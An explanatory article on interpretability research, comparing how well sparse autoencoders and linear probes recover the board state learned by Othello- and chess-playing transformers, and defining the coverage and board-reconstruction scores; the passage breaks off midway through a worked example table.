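# How much of a sequence model's world model sparse autoencoders recover, and how to measure it

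## Game-playing transformers, probes and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes internally. A standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds those numbers from a few active units out of thousands. Researchers hope that each unit will correspond to something a person can recognise. They train the SAE without labels, so it may find things that nobody thought to look for. But nobody has a list of everything an ideal SAE would find in a language model, so it is hard to say what share a real one has found.

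Board games offer a way round this. A network trained to continue records of Othello or chess games learns a representation of the current board. Such an internal representation of the state behind the input is usually called a world model. A short program can compute the true contents of every square, so researchers can check an SAE against the right answer. Classifiers trained with labels read the board from these networks almost perfectly, while SAEs recover much of it but score lower. The gap depends heavily on how one measures it, and the measures make sense only after the models, the classifiers and the SAEs have been explained.

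### Two models that never receive a board

Both game models are transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. During training it receives the start of a sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave to the actual next token, the larger the penalty, called the loss. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss over millions of sequences. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that this objective does little to determine how a network meets it. Counts of which words tend to follow which would reduce the loss somewhat, and so might an internal model of whatever the text describes.

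At each token position the transformer carries a vector, which in these game models is a list of 512 numbers. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write one layer as two additions:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_{h} \text{Att}_h(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

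The attention heads, $\text{Att}_h$, bring in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. The value of this vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. Probes and SAEs both take activations as input.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

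In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the original Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. It has 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The training data were 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, so the model could learn which moves are legal but not strategy. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The rate was 5.17% for a version trained on about 112,000 games between human players.

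Memorising whole games cannot explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues generated another 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree. A model trained on these games still had an error rate of only 0.02% on sequences absent from its training data.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained Chess-GPT, a chess counterpart to Othello-GPT, on 16 million human games from the public Lichess database. He suspected that the Othello model trained on human games had had too little data. Chess-GPT reads each game as text in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), with one character per token. Karvonen trained an 8-layer version with the same architecture as Othello-GPT and a 16-layer version. He reports a legal move rate for the 8-layer model of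 99.6% in one place and 99.8% in a separate test on 5,000 positions; later papers use the higher figure. The 8-layer model also won 46% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, roughly 1300 Elo.

Both models receive only the moves, not the board itself. Working out the board from the moves takes substantial computation, especially in Othello. Whether a square is occupied follows directly from the list of moves, since discs never leave the board, but a disc's colour can change many times and depends on the order of the moves around it.

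### How researchers found the board

A probe is a classifier that researchers train, with labels, to read some property from a network's activations. The simplest kind is linear. For one Othello square it multiplies the activation by a table of weights and turns the result into three probabilities:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{3 \times 512}$$

Because a linear probe can do little more than weigh and add, its success suggests that the network has already done the hard part.

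Li and colleagues first used linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, with poor results. The error rate never fell below 20%, compared with 27 to 29% for linear probes on an untrained network. They then tried two-layer probes, which can represent nonlinear relations. The error rate fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer, but stayed at about 26% on the untrained network. In 2022, these results suggested that Othello-GPT represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

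Nanda and colleagues overturned that conclusion in 2023 by changing the labels. Othello-GPT predicts black's and white's moves in alternation, and a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. So they labelled each square "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from that player's point of view, and linear probes classified the squares with over 99% accuracy in the later layers.

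Suppose that one direction in the residual stream represents "this disc belongs to the player to move". A high value along that direction marks a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns. A linear probe uses the same weights on every turn, so it cannot recover "black" from this direction, which explains why the old labels failed. A two-layer probe can recover it by combining the direction with information about whose turn it is.

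Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same contrast in a model they trained themselves. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their linear probes after each layer.

| Layer | Black, white, empty | Mine, theirs, empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
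| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

More recent work is consistent with these findings. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained probes on 50,000 games and reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 others at the end of layer 5 (the sixth layer, since they count from zero). To check for a second copy of the board in the same activations, they deleted the directions their probes used and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy dropped to 33%, which they count as chance for three classes, so the original probes seem to read the only linear copy of the board at that layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them induce the board layout when they learn the game.

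For chess, Karvonen trained two sets of 64 linear probes per layer, one set for white's moves and one for black's. Each probe classifies one square into one of 13 categories (six kinds of piece in two colours, or empty). The best probes on the 8-layer model reached 99.1% accuracy, after the sixth layer. Probes on an untrained network reached 75.0%, because many squares are empty or hold the expected piece. The trained model also represents player skill. A linear probe distinguished strong players from weak ones with 88.6% accuracy, against 70.2% on the untrained network, so even perfect recovery of the board would miss some of what the model represents.

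High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the network might never use it. To test for use, researchers edit the activation and watch the predicted moves. Li and colleagues did this with gradient descent, nudging the activation until their nonlinear probe reported a board with one disc flipped. Nanda and colleagues needed only an addition:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the probe's direction for a label such as "mine" on a given square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. If the altered position has $N$ legal moves, the errors are the illegal moves among the model's top $N$ predictions plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, flipping a disc by vector addition reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues had already found that such edits work even for positions that no legal game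 can reach, so the model was not just relying on boards it had seen in training.

The same kind of edit also works in chess, but it is less precise. Karvonen edited the model's activations to delete a piece it was about to move, then checked whether its new moves were legal on the board without that piece. For the 8-layer model, the edit raised the share of legal moves from 41.0% to 90.4%. It also blurred the model's representation of neighbouring pieces.

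A probe can perfectly read a property from an activation that the network has stopped using, or never used. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where probes are most accurate. In a one-layer model, a linear probe could read the board, but editing the board representation did not change the moves as it should have. Probing the 64 squares one at a time also doesn't show whether they form a single coherent board, which is contested.

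### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A probe can find only properties its trainer had labels for, as the earlier use of "black" and "white" labels shows. An SAE is meant to find structure without labels. It relies on the hypothesis that networks represent each property as a direction in activation space, and that they can represent more properties than they have dimensions as long as few are present at once. Chess fits this description because there are 64 × 12 = 768 possible facts of the form "this piece is on this square", more than the 512 dimensions of Chess-GPT's residual stream, and at most 32 of them are true at once.

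The basic SAE has two halves. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry $f_i$ is one latent, and its direction is the column $d_i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a fixed offset plus the sum of these directions, each scaled by how active its latent is. The set of directions is called the SAE's dictionary. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth layer, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents each. For comparison, in *Scaling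 and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared length of the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents at a time to rebuild each activation, and we would have little reason to expect any of them to mean anything. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input.

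Raising $\lambda$ lowers L0 but makes the reconstruction worse. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) notes that, for a given dictionary size and training method, one typically cannot gain sparsity without losing fidelity. An SAE's reconstruction quality therefore has to be judged relative to its L0, so researchers compare SAEs using curves of reconstruction quality against L0.

Even the best possible curve of reconstruction against sparsity would not show whether the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE that assigns a separate latent to every point in the space. This SAE reconstructs perfectly with an L0 of 1 but discovers no structure.

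The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Take an activation that lies exactly 3 units along one dictionary direction, and set $\lambda = 1$. The loss is then $(3 - f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 2.5$. The SAE has picked the right latent and still understates it, because every unit of activation costs something. What researchers want to penalise is the number of active latents, but that number moves in whole steps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. Most of the variants that followed the basic design are attempts to get round this:

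- The ReLU SAE is the baseline above, with ReLU as its activation function and the sum of activations as its penalty.
- The gated SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separates the decision whether a latent is on from the estimate of how strong it is, and penalises only the decision.
- The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input, which fixes L0 directly.
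- The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives every latent its own threshold, sets anything below it to zero and leaves anything above it untouched. It penalises L0 itself, using an approximate gradient to train the thresholds.
- The p-annealed SAE of Karvonen and colleagues keeps the baseline design but replaces the penalty by $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, so that the penalty gradually comes to resemble a count.

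*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a refinement of TopK that has since become common. It selects the top activations across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, and the SAE works like a JumpReLU one. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK.

### Latents and features

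Researchers use the word "feature" in two ways. Karvonen et al. and Rajamanoharan et al. use it for the units of an SAE, while Gao et al. call those units latents and keep "feature" for what the units may or may not recover. The second usage is safer when asking how much an SAE recovers, because calling every unit a feature assumes part of the answer. Below, a latent is a unit of the SAE, and a feature is a property that the sequence model represents, whether or not any latent matches it.

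Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature as a task-relevant dimension along which a model learns to tell inputs apart. They think a unit representing a feature should not only be active whenever the property is present but also causally affect what the model does. Their example is a latent that Anthropic researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

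Latents and features may not correspond one to one. Karvonen and colleagues report that many latents in their game SAEs track only surface facts about the input, such as the presence of a certain token. A feature may also have no latent of its own, or be split among several, each active in some of the positions where the feature is present.

### Scoring a latent as a detector

Researchers test whether a latent matches a property by counting each activation of the latent as a prediction that the property is present. For the game-playing models, they use board state properties, which are yes-or-no facts about the board that code can check, such as "my knight is on f3".

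Suppose that this is true in 20 positions out of 100, and that a latent is active in 10 positions, 9 of which do have the knight on f3. Precision is the share of the latent's alarms that are right, here 9/10 = 0.90. Recall is the share of the true cases that it catches, here 9/20 = 0.45. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.45}{0.90 + 0.45} = 0.60$$

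and it stays low if either of them is low.

Accuracy would overstate how well this latent performs. The latent is correct on 88 positions out of 100 (9 true positives and 79 true negatives), but a latent that never activated would be correct on 80 and have an F1 of zero. Accuracy would be far more misleading for chess, where nearly all board facts are false at any moment.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold for counting a latent as active. It is the probability that the latent's activation is higher at a randomly chosen position with the property than at a randomly chosen position without it, with ties counting half. A detector no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If the single false alarm above is weaker than all nine correct detections, the latent's AUROC is 0.72.

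F1 and AUROC can diverge when a property is rare. If we add 720 more positions without the knight and the latent gives false alarms at the same rate as before, it has 10 false alarms and 9 correct detections. Precision falls to 0.47 and F1 to 0.46, while AUROC stays at 0.72. For the same reason, the 99.4% accuracy of an Othello probe can't be compared directly with the F1 score of a latent. Karvonen and colleagues score both probes and SAEs with the same F1-based metric before comparing them.

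## Three answers to how much a sparse autoencoder captures

On that shared scale, the best Othello SAE that Karvonen and colleagues trained reconstructs the board with an F1 score of 0.95, while linear probes reach 0.99. A few months earlier, in 2024, Robert Huben, who had co-written one of the 2023 papers that brought SAEs to language models, trained an SAE on his own Othello model. It had accurate latents for only 33 of the 180 board facts that his probes could decode.

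The two experiments counted differently, which accounts for some of the contrast. But researchers also disagree about what such results mean. Some think that SAEs recover most of what a model represents, and that better training or better descriptions will account for the rest. Others think that SAEs miss a large part, and that they miss it systematically. A third group thinks that there is no single fraction to find, because the answer depends on which list of properties one checks. These views overlap, and Karvonen and colleagues provide evidence for all of them.

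### Most of the state is there

SAEs are trained without board labels, so it is surprising that their features recover a nearly complete board, and this is the main reason for optimism. Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of each game model with random weights, and these recovered hardly any of the board. The high scores must therefore come from something the game models learned.

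The latents also capture more than the location of pieces. One chess latent is active when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces stand. Another is active on moves that respond to a diagonal check by creating a pin (a piece is pinned when moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it). The SAE isolated these situations, which chess players have names for, without using labels.

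One explanation for what SAEs fail to recover is that they were too small or badly trained. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 latents scored better at recovering the board than SAEs with 4,096, and that changing the sparsity penalty also helped. If two modest changes narrow the gap, at least some of it is due to those particular SAEs rather than to the method.

Another explanation is that an SAE may have found a real property of the game that nobody has written a test for. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) makes the most careful case for this. It starts from an ambiguity in all work on large language models. When an SAE fails to capture some behaviour, the SAE's design may be at fault, its training may have been too short, or the model may not represent the relevant information sparsely. Researchers usually can't tell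 which.

Zhang tried to remove the ambiguity by working with a small model that plays Othello on a 6×6 board. He trained SAEs until replacing the model's activations with their output barely changed its accuracy at predicting legal moves, which stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%, against 99.62% without the SAE. He argues that poor training therefore can't explain why some latents remain hard to understand. He also wrote about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the game and checked whether simple rules built from them could predict when each latent was active. The rules failed for about a fifth of the latents, and a much more powerful classifier using the same descriptions did little better. Zhang concludes that the descriptions are the main bottleneck.

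I would be cautious about how much this says about the board, however.

Zhang trained his SAEs to preserve the model's predictions with few active latents, and the training loss contained no term for reconstructing the activation. Such an SAE can drop any board fact that doesn't affect the next move without losing accuracy. He also tested whether each latent has a description, not whether each board fact has a latent, so a dictionary could pass his test perfectly and still miss half the board. He attributes some of the difficulty to the model itself, since its later layers seem to combine simple facts into patterns that no short rule describes.

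Linear probes may also be a poor standard for judging SAEs. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares the two on an Othello model and finds that SAEs recover features more robustly and separate them better, while probes mainly detect whatever helps them classify. On this account, scoring an SAE against a probe is unfair because only the probe is trained on labels.

Karvonen and colleagues take the remaining performance gap between their SAEs and the probes as a sign that the SAEs miss some of what the model represents.

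### A known part is missing

Huben's argument starts with the contents of the board's squares, which everyone agrees the model represents. He described these as "called-shot" features, after the pool player who names the pocket before hitting the ball. Probes had shown that the model represents them as directions, and people understand them easily. If an SAE found them, that would be some evidence that SAEs also find the important features of language models, and if it missed them, that would be a counterexample. A failure couldn't be blamed on a lack of words for the features, because "this square holds my disc" is a clear description.

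The misses in Huben's experiment followed a pattern. His first SAE had nine accurate latents, and all nine detected whether a square was empty. The SAE captured almost nothing about whose disc lies on a square, which is harder to determine. Huben repeated the training with ten random seeds and kept getting latents for the same regions, mostly in the corners (where discs never change colour) and near the centre. If limited capacity were the only cause, the SAEs might have missed different facts each time.

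Huben's model was weak. About 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the original Othello-GPT, and his probes misclassified one square in ten. Another team told him it had found much the same on the original model but had not written up the results. Huben asked readers not to conclude that they should throw out SAEs. He claimed that an SAE can produce many interpretable latents and still miss a large set of interpretable features.

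Researchers have less control over a language model, but they can study what the SAE fails to capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) did this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* for SAEs trained on the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They call the variance in the activations that the SAE fails to explain "dark matter". They found that large SAEs mostly struggle with the same pieces of text as small ones. In the middle layers, part of the error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided L0 stayed the same. They suspect that SAEs may be unable to learn some subspaces of the activations, and they want better SAEs, not only larger ones.

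This supports Huben only partly, because unexplained variance doesn't show which properties the SAE missed. The reconstruction could omit a feature with a short vector and the variance explained would hardly change, while a large error might contain nothing of interest. Gao and colleagues first noticed an error that adding latents did not seem to remove, and suggested that it might come from dense structure such as random noise. One could accept every measurement in Engels and colleagues and still think that SAEs recover nearly everything worth recovering.

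Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, gives a blunter reason for thinking that what is missing matters. If one inserts one of the best SAEs he knew of into a language model, he estimates, the model usually predicts text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. The estimate relies on extrapolating the known relation between training compute and loss, so it is rough. But it shows how a percentage can mislead. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 if one deletes the activation and to 2.2 if one replaces it with the SAE's reconstruction. The usual measure, loss recovered, is then

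$$\frac{12.0 - 2.2}{12.0 - 2.0} = 0.98$$

which sounds excellent. Yet a language model may need many times more training compute to get from 2.2 to 2.0.

### "You don't get to pick the ontology"

Joseph Bloom, who had released a set of open SAEs for the language model GPT-2, objected to Huben's conclusion. "You don't get to pick the ontology," he wrote. An ontology is the set of things and properties used to describe a world. A person would describe an Othello board in terms of squares and discs, but the model may represent the game differently. Bloom finds SAEs exciting because they can reveal something that nobody expected.

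He did not think a successful probe implied that an SAE should find the same property. That expectation would require knowing much more about how Othello-GPT computes its moves. The only simple fact he considered an obvious candidate for a latent was "this square is a legal move". Until researchers understand the model better, they can say that an SAE didn't recover what they expected, but they can hardly say that it failed.

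Bloom also pointed out that the sparsity penalty favours combinations. Suppose that the model has a direction $a$ for "c4 holds my disc", and directions $b$ and $b'$ for "d4 holds my disc" and "d4 holds their disc". Let all of them have length 1 and stand at right angles, and consider only positions where d4 is occupied. Whenever c4 holds my disc, the activation is then $a + b$ or $a + b'$. An SAE with one latent per direction needs two active latents, each with an activation of 1, and pays a penalty of $2\lambda$. But an SAE could instead learn the two combined directions

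$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{a+b'}{\sqrt{2}}$$

It then reconstructs the same activations exactly with a single latent at $\sqrt{2}$, and the sparsity penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. However, giving combinations their own latents uses up more of the dictionary.

In this example the model represents "c4 holds my disc", but the lower-loss SAE has no single latent for it. If the two cases are equally common, each combined latent detects the fact with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The SAE still captures the fact, which holds whenever either latent is active. Bloom therefore predicted that a classifier using a few latents together should read the board well, even where no single latent does. This prediction makes his objection testable, and Huben agreed that somebody should test it.

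Huben himself found a latent that fits the objection, since its pattern is clear but was not on his list. It was active when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs, and more weakly active when the same was true of the neighbouring line.

Huben accepted that researchers don't get to pick the ontology, but saw that as the problem. Othello-GPT might contain both a description of the board that people can understand and an alien one. An SAE might then find many interpretable latents and still miss the human description. He also considered the same failure in an artificial general intelligence. People trying to interpret it would look through thousands of sensible latents and have no sign that the same activations contained a more useful description.

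Huben has the stronger argument in one respect, because the list of squares is more than a human habit that he projected onto the model. The edits by Nanda and colleagues showed that the model uses the "mine" and "theirs" directions when it predicts moves. But it may use other directions too, and a sparse dictionary need not have a separate latent for each "mine" or "theirs" direction, so Bloom's point about combinations still holds.

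It also applies to more careful scores than Huben's. Karvonen and colleagues concede that their measures are sensitive to the preconceptions of the researchers who choose the properties. They chose the properties for chess strategy themselves, drawing on their knowledge of the game and earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. Even with an agreed list of properties, the score depends heavily on the rule for matching latents to them. Their best score for Othello is 0.95 if all the latents may contribute to reconstructing the board, but 0.52 if each fact must have a single latent that detects it.

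*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, defines recoverability only relative to a specified target structure. In an artificial dataset, the target is the set of directions that generated the data. No such set is available for a language model, so saying that an SAE "captures 80% of the features" has no clear meaning without a specified target.

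### Looking for what nobody listed

If a score depends on the list, perhaps researchers should use SAEs where they have no list. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is what SAEs are good at. They distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. Detecting whether a text mentions dogs and making a chatbot less sycophantic both involve acting on known concepts, because the researcher names the concept at the start. In discovery, the concept is the result, though it may be a familiar one. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts which headlines people click on.

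The distinction is meant to explain some puzzling results. Two large evaluations in 2025 found that SAEs did worse than simple methods at detecting and steering concepts, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave SAE research lower priority. Peng and colleagues observe that both evaluations started from known concepts, where they think SAEs should be expected to struggle. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier trained on the original has an advantage.

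By contrast, the successes they cite use SAEs to find concepts that researchers can then test directly. In one, researchers trained an SAE on representations of news headlines, picked out the latents that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe those latents. In another, researchers at Anthropic studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet. A unit for "rabbit" was already active right after the first line, which ended in "grab it", and this suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. Such findings can survive an unreliable latent because the researcher can test the concept without it, whereas a detector's output depends on the latent each time it is used.

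Peng and colleagues do not discuss whether an SAE should be complete, but their argument bears fairly directly on that question. Comparing probes and SAEs on a chessboard tests them on known concepts, so Peng and colleagues would expect the SAE to score lower, and the lower score is little evidence of how useful the SAE is for discovering unknown concepts.

Othello is a good test of this idea because the first researchers to probe for the board used the wrong labels. Karvonen and colleagues found that the interpretable latents in their SAEs typically describe the board relative to the player whose turn it is. If someone had trained such an SAE in 2022, it might have suggested the right labels a year before Nanda and colleagues found them. Huben's SAE probably would not have, since nearly all its accurate latents were about empty squares. An incomplete SAE can therefore still help researchers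 discover concepts, but its usefulness depends on which concepts are missing, because researchers can only check the ones it finds.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider work with known concepts, such as steering, more important. They also don't rule out that SAEs will become competitive at it.

### What divides them

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of what an SAE should capture. Huben uses the contents of the 64 squares, Engels and colleagues use the variance of the activations, and Zhang uses the model's ability to predict legal moves when he judges whether his SAEs are good enough. An SAE could do well on any one of these and badly on the others. The game models also may not hold one complete board. If a model only tracks the parts it needs for its next move, an SAE can't be faulted for not recovering the rest.

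A fact without its own latent may be lost or spread over several latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one way it can be spread, called absorption. A specialised latent partly replaces a more general one, which then stays inactive even though its property is present. An inactive latent therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone. If the information is spread out, some combination of latents will recover it; otherwise, it should appear in the reconstruction error. Training probes on the error can show whether it contains readable facts about the board or mostly noise.

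Karvonen and colleagues reconstructed boards better with larger dictionaries, while Engels and colleagues found that part of the error did not shrink as dictionaries grew. These findings can both be right, since the two groups measured different things in different models. The number of latents an SAE can use at a time also matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 latents at a time and only 23.4% when it could use 50. The data and the list of features had the same source in both cases.

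How to deal with an incomplete SAE depends on the task. Training a probe may be the simplest way to monitor a model for a property that one can already name and has labels for. A partial dictionary can be very useful for finding out what a model represents. The hard case, which worried Huben, is when someone wants to conclude that there is nothing alarming in the model because they found nothing alarming in the dictionary.

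## Scoring how much of a game board is recovered

The simplest way to score a dictionary is to list the facts it ought to contain and count how many have a latent that detects them well. Huben did this for Othello with a list of 192 facts, three for each square: it is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or holds a disc of the opponent. A latent counted as detecting a fact if its AUROC for that fact was above 0.9.

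Huben put linear probes through the same test, to see which facts the model represented at all. A probe returns three numbers for each square, $a$, $b$ and $c$, one per state. AUROC needs a single number, so he scored the first state by

$$a - \tfrac{1}{2}(b + c)$$

and the other two in the same way. The probes passed on 180 of the 192 facts. The 12 failures all concerned the four central squares, which already hold discs when the game starts.

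Huben's SAE had 1,024 latents, twice the width of the residual stream, and was trained on activations from layer 6. About 122 latents were active at a time, and the reconstruction left 17% of the variance unexplained. The SAE had passing latents for 9 of the 180 facts. For disc colour, the best AUROC was 0.86 on a corner square and 0.83 on the other squares. At readers' suggestion, Huben gave the encoder and decoder separate weights and tried earlier layers, and the count rose from 9 to 33.

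Random variation in training can't explain such a low count, since ten runs with different seeds favoured the same parts of the board. The weak game model is a more likely explanation, since Huben trained it on 640,000 games, compared with 20 million for the original Othello-GPT. But the team that trained SAEs of several sizes on the original model, also at layer 6, found much the same, though it gave no figures.

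The SAE may also have needed more data. Huben trained it on four passes through 100,000 games, using 52 positions from each, which comes to about 21 million activations. Karvonen and colleagues later used 300 million.

A cut-off also discards information, since a dictionary whose best latents all had an AUROC of 0.89 would score zero. Huben himself called the cut-off semi-arbitrary.

### Coverage

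Karvonen and colleagues replaced the pass mark with an average, which they call coverage. It is defined over a set $\mathcal{G}$ of board state properties. For Othello, the set has 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 properties, "my disc is here" and "their disc is here" for every square. It has no properties for empty squares, which were the only kind that Huben's first SAE detected well. For chess, the set has 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 properties.

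Each latent first has to become a yes-or-no detector. Let $f_i^{\max}$ be the highest activation that latent $i$ reaches on a large sample. The latent counts as on when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of that maximum:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fraction matters because latents tend to be more reliable when they are strongly active. Karvonen gives an example in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the paper. When latent 172 of a chess SAE is active at all, there is a 98% chance that a white knight is on f3 and a 79% chance that a black bishop is on g4. When the latent is above half its maximum, the chance of the bishop rises to 98%. However, a high threshold lowers recall because weak activations no longer count.

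For each property, one then computes the F1 score of every latent at every threshold from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, keeps the best, and averages over the properties:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t} \max_{i} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

The formula as written allows a different threshold for each property, but the paper's text describes choosing one threshold for the whole dictionary, which cannot give a higher score. The best threshold was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

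Karvonen treats coverage as a rough measure of whether each latent represents a single thing, but concedes that nobody knows the highest score to expect. If the model represents combinations of pieces, a faithful SAE could score well below 1.

The score of a useless dictionary isn't zero either. Take a latent that is active at every position, and a property that is true in a share $p$ of positions. The latent's recall is 1 and its precision is $p$, so

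$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For a property that is true 35% of the time, this gives 0.52, even though the latent carries no information. This may matter for the chess property "the player to move could give check". The best SAE had a coverage of 0.54 for it, while an SAE for a chess model with random weights had 0.52. The 0.54 is therefore hardly evidence that the SAE found the property.

### Board reconstruction

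Coverage gives full credit for a fact only if one latent detects it alone. The second score of Karvonen and colleagues, board reconstruction, lets latents work together. On 1,000 games, the researchers check each latent against every property. If a property holds in at least 95% of the positions where the latent is on, they attach that property to the latent as a label. A latent can get several labels or none. They then take 1,000 other games and predict that a property holds whenever at least one latent with that label is on:

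$$\mathcal{P}_g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ for some latent } i \text{ with label } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Finally they compare the predicted board $\mathcal{P}(x)$ with the true board $b(x)$:

$$\text{Rec} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \max_{t} F_1\big(\mathcal{P}(x);\, b(x)\big)$$

The rule requires high precision but no minimum recall, so a latent can be useful even if it is active in only a few of the positions where its label is true. Karvonen took the idea partly from research on chess experts, who remember realistic positions well but not random placements of pieces, which suggests that they store patterns of pieces. A network might do the same. Latent 172 would be consistent with this, since it gets one label for the knight and, at a high threshold, a second for the bishop.

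The 95% figure is arbitrary, as Karvonen says, and it doesn't guarantee that the combined predictions are 95% precise. Suppose that ten latents share the label "my disc is on c4", and that each is active in 100 positions and right in 95 of them. If they are all right in the same 95 positions but each is wrong in a different five, the rule predicts the disc in 145 positions and is wrong in 50 of them, so its precision is only 66%. A high reconstruction score therefore shows that errors of this kind are uncommon in that dictionary.

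Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reused the software from Karvonen and colleagues to study how Othello-GPT represents the rules of the game. They say they require each label to rest on at least ten positions, which removes some labels that would arise by chance. They also describe pooling the hits and errors from all boards and computing F1 once, whereas the formula above averages the F1 scores of individual boards.

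### Both scores on a two-fact board

A tiny example shows how far the two scores can diverge. Suppose there are only two facts, A and B, which are independent and each true half the time. The dictionary has two perfect latents, one for "A and B" and one for "A without B". The four possible cases are equally common:

| Case | True facts | Latent that is on | Facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
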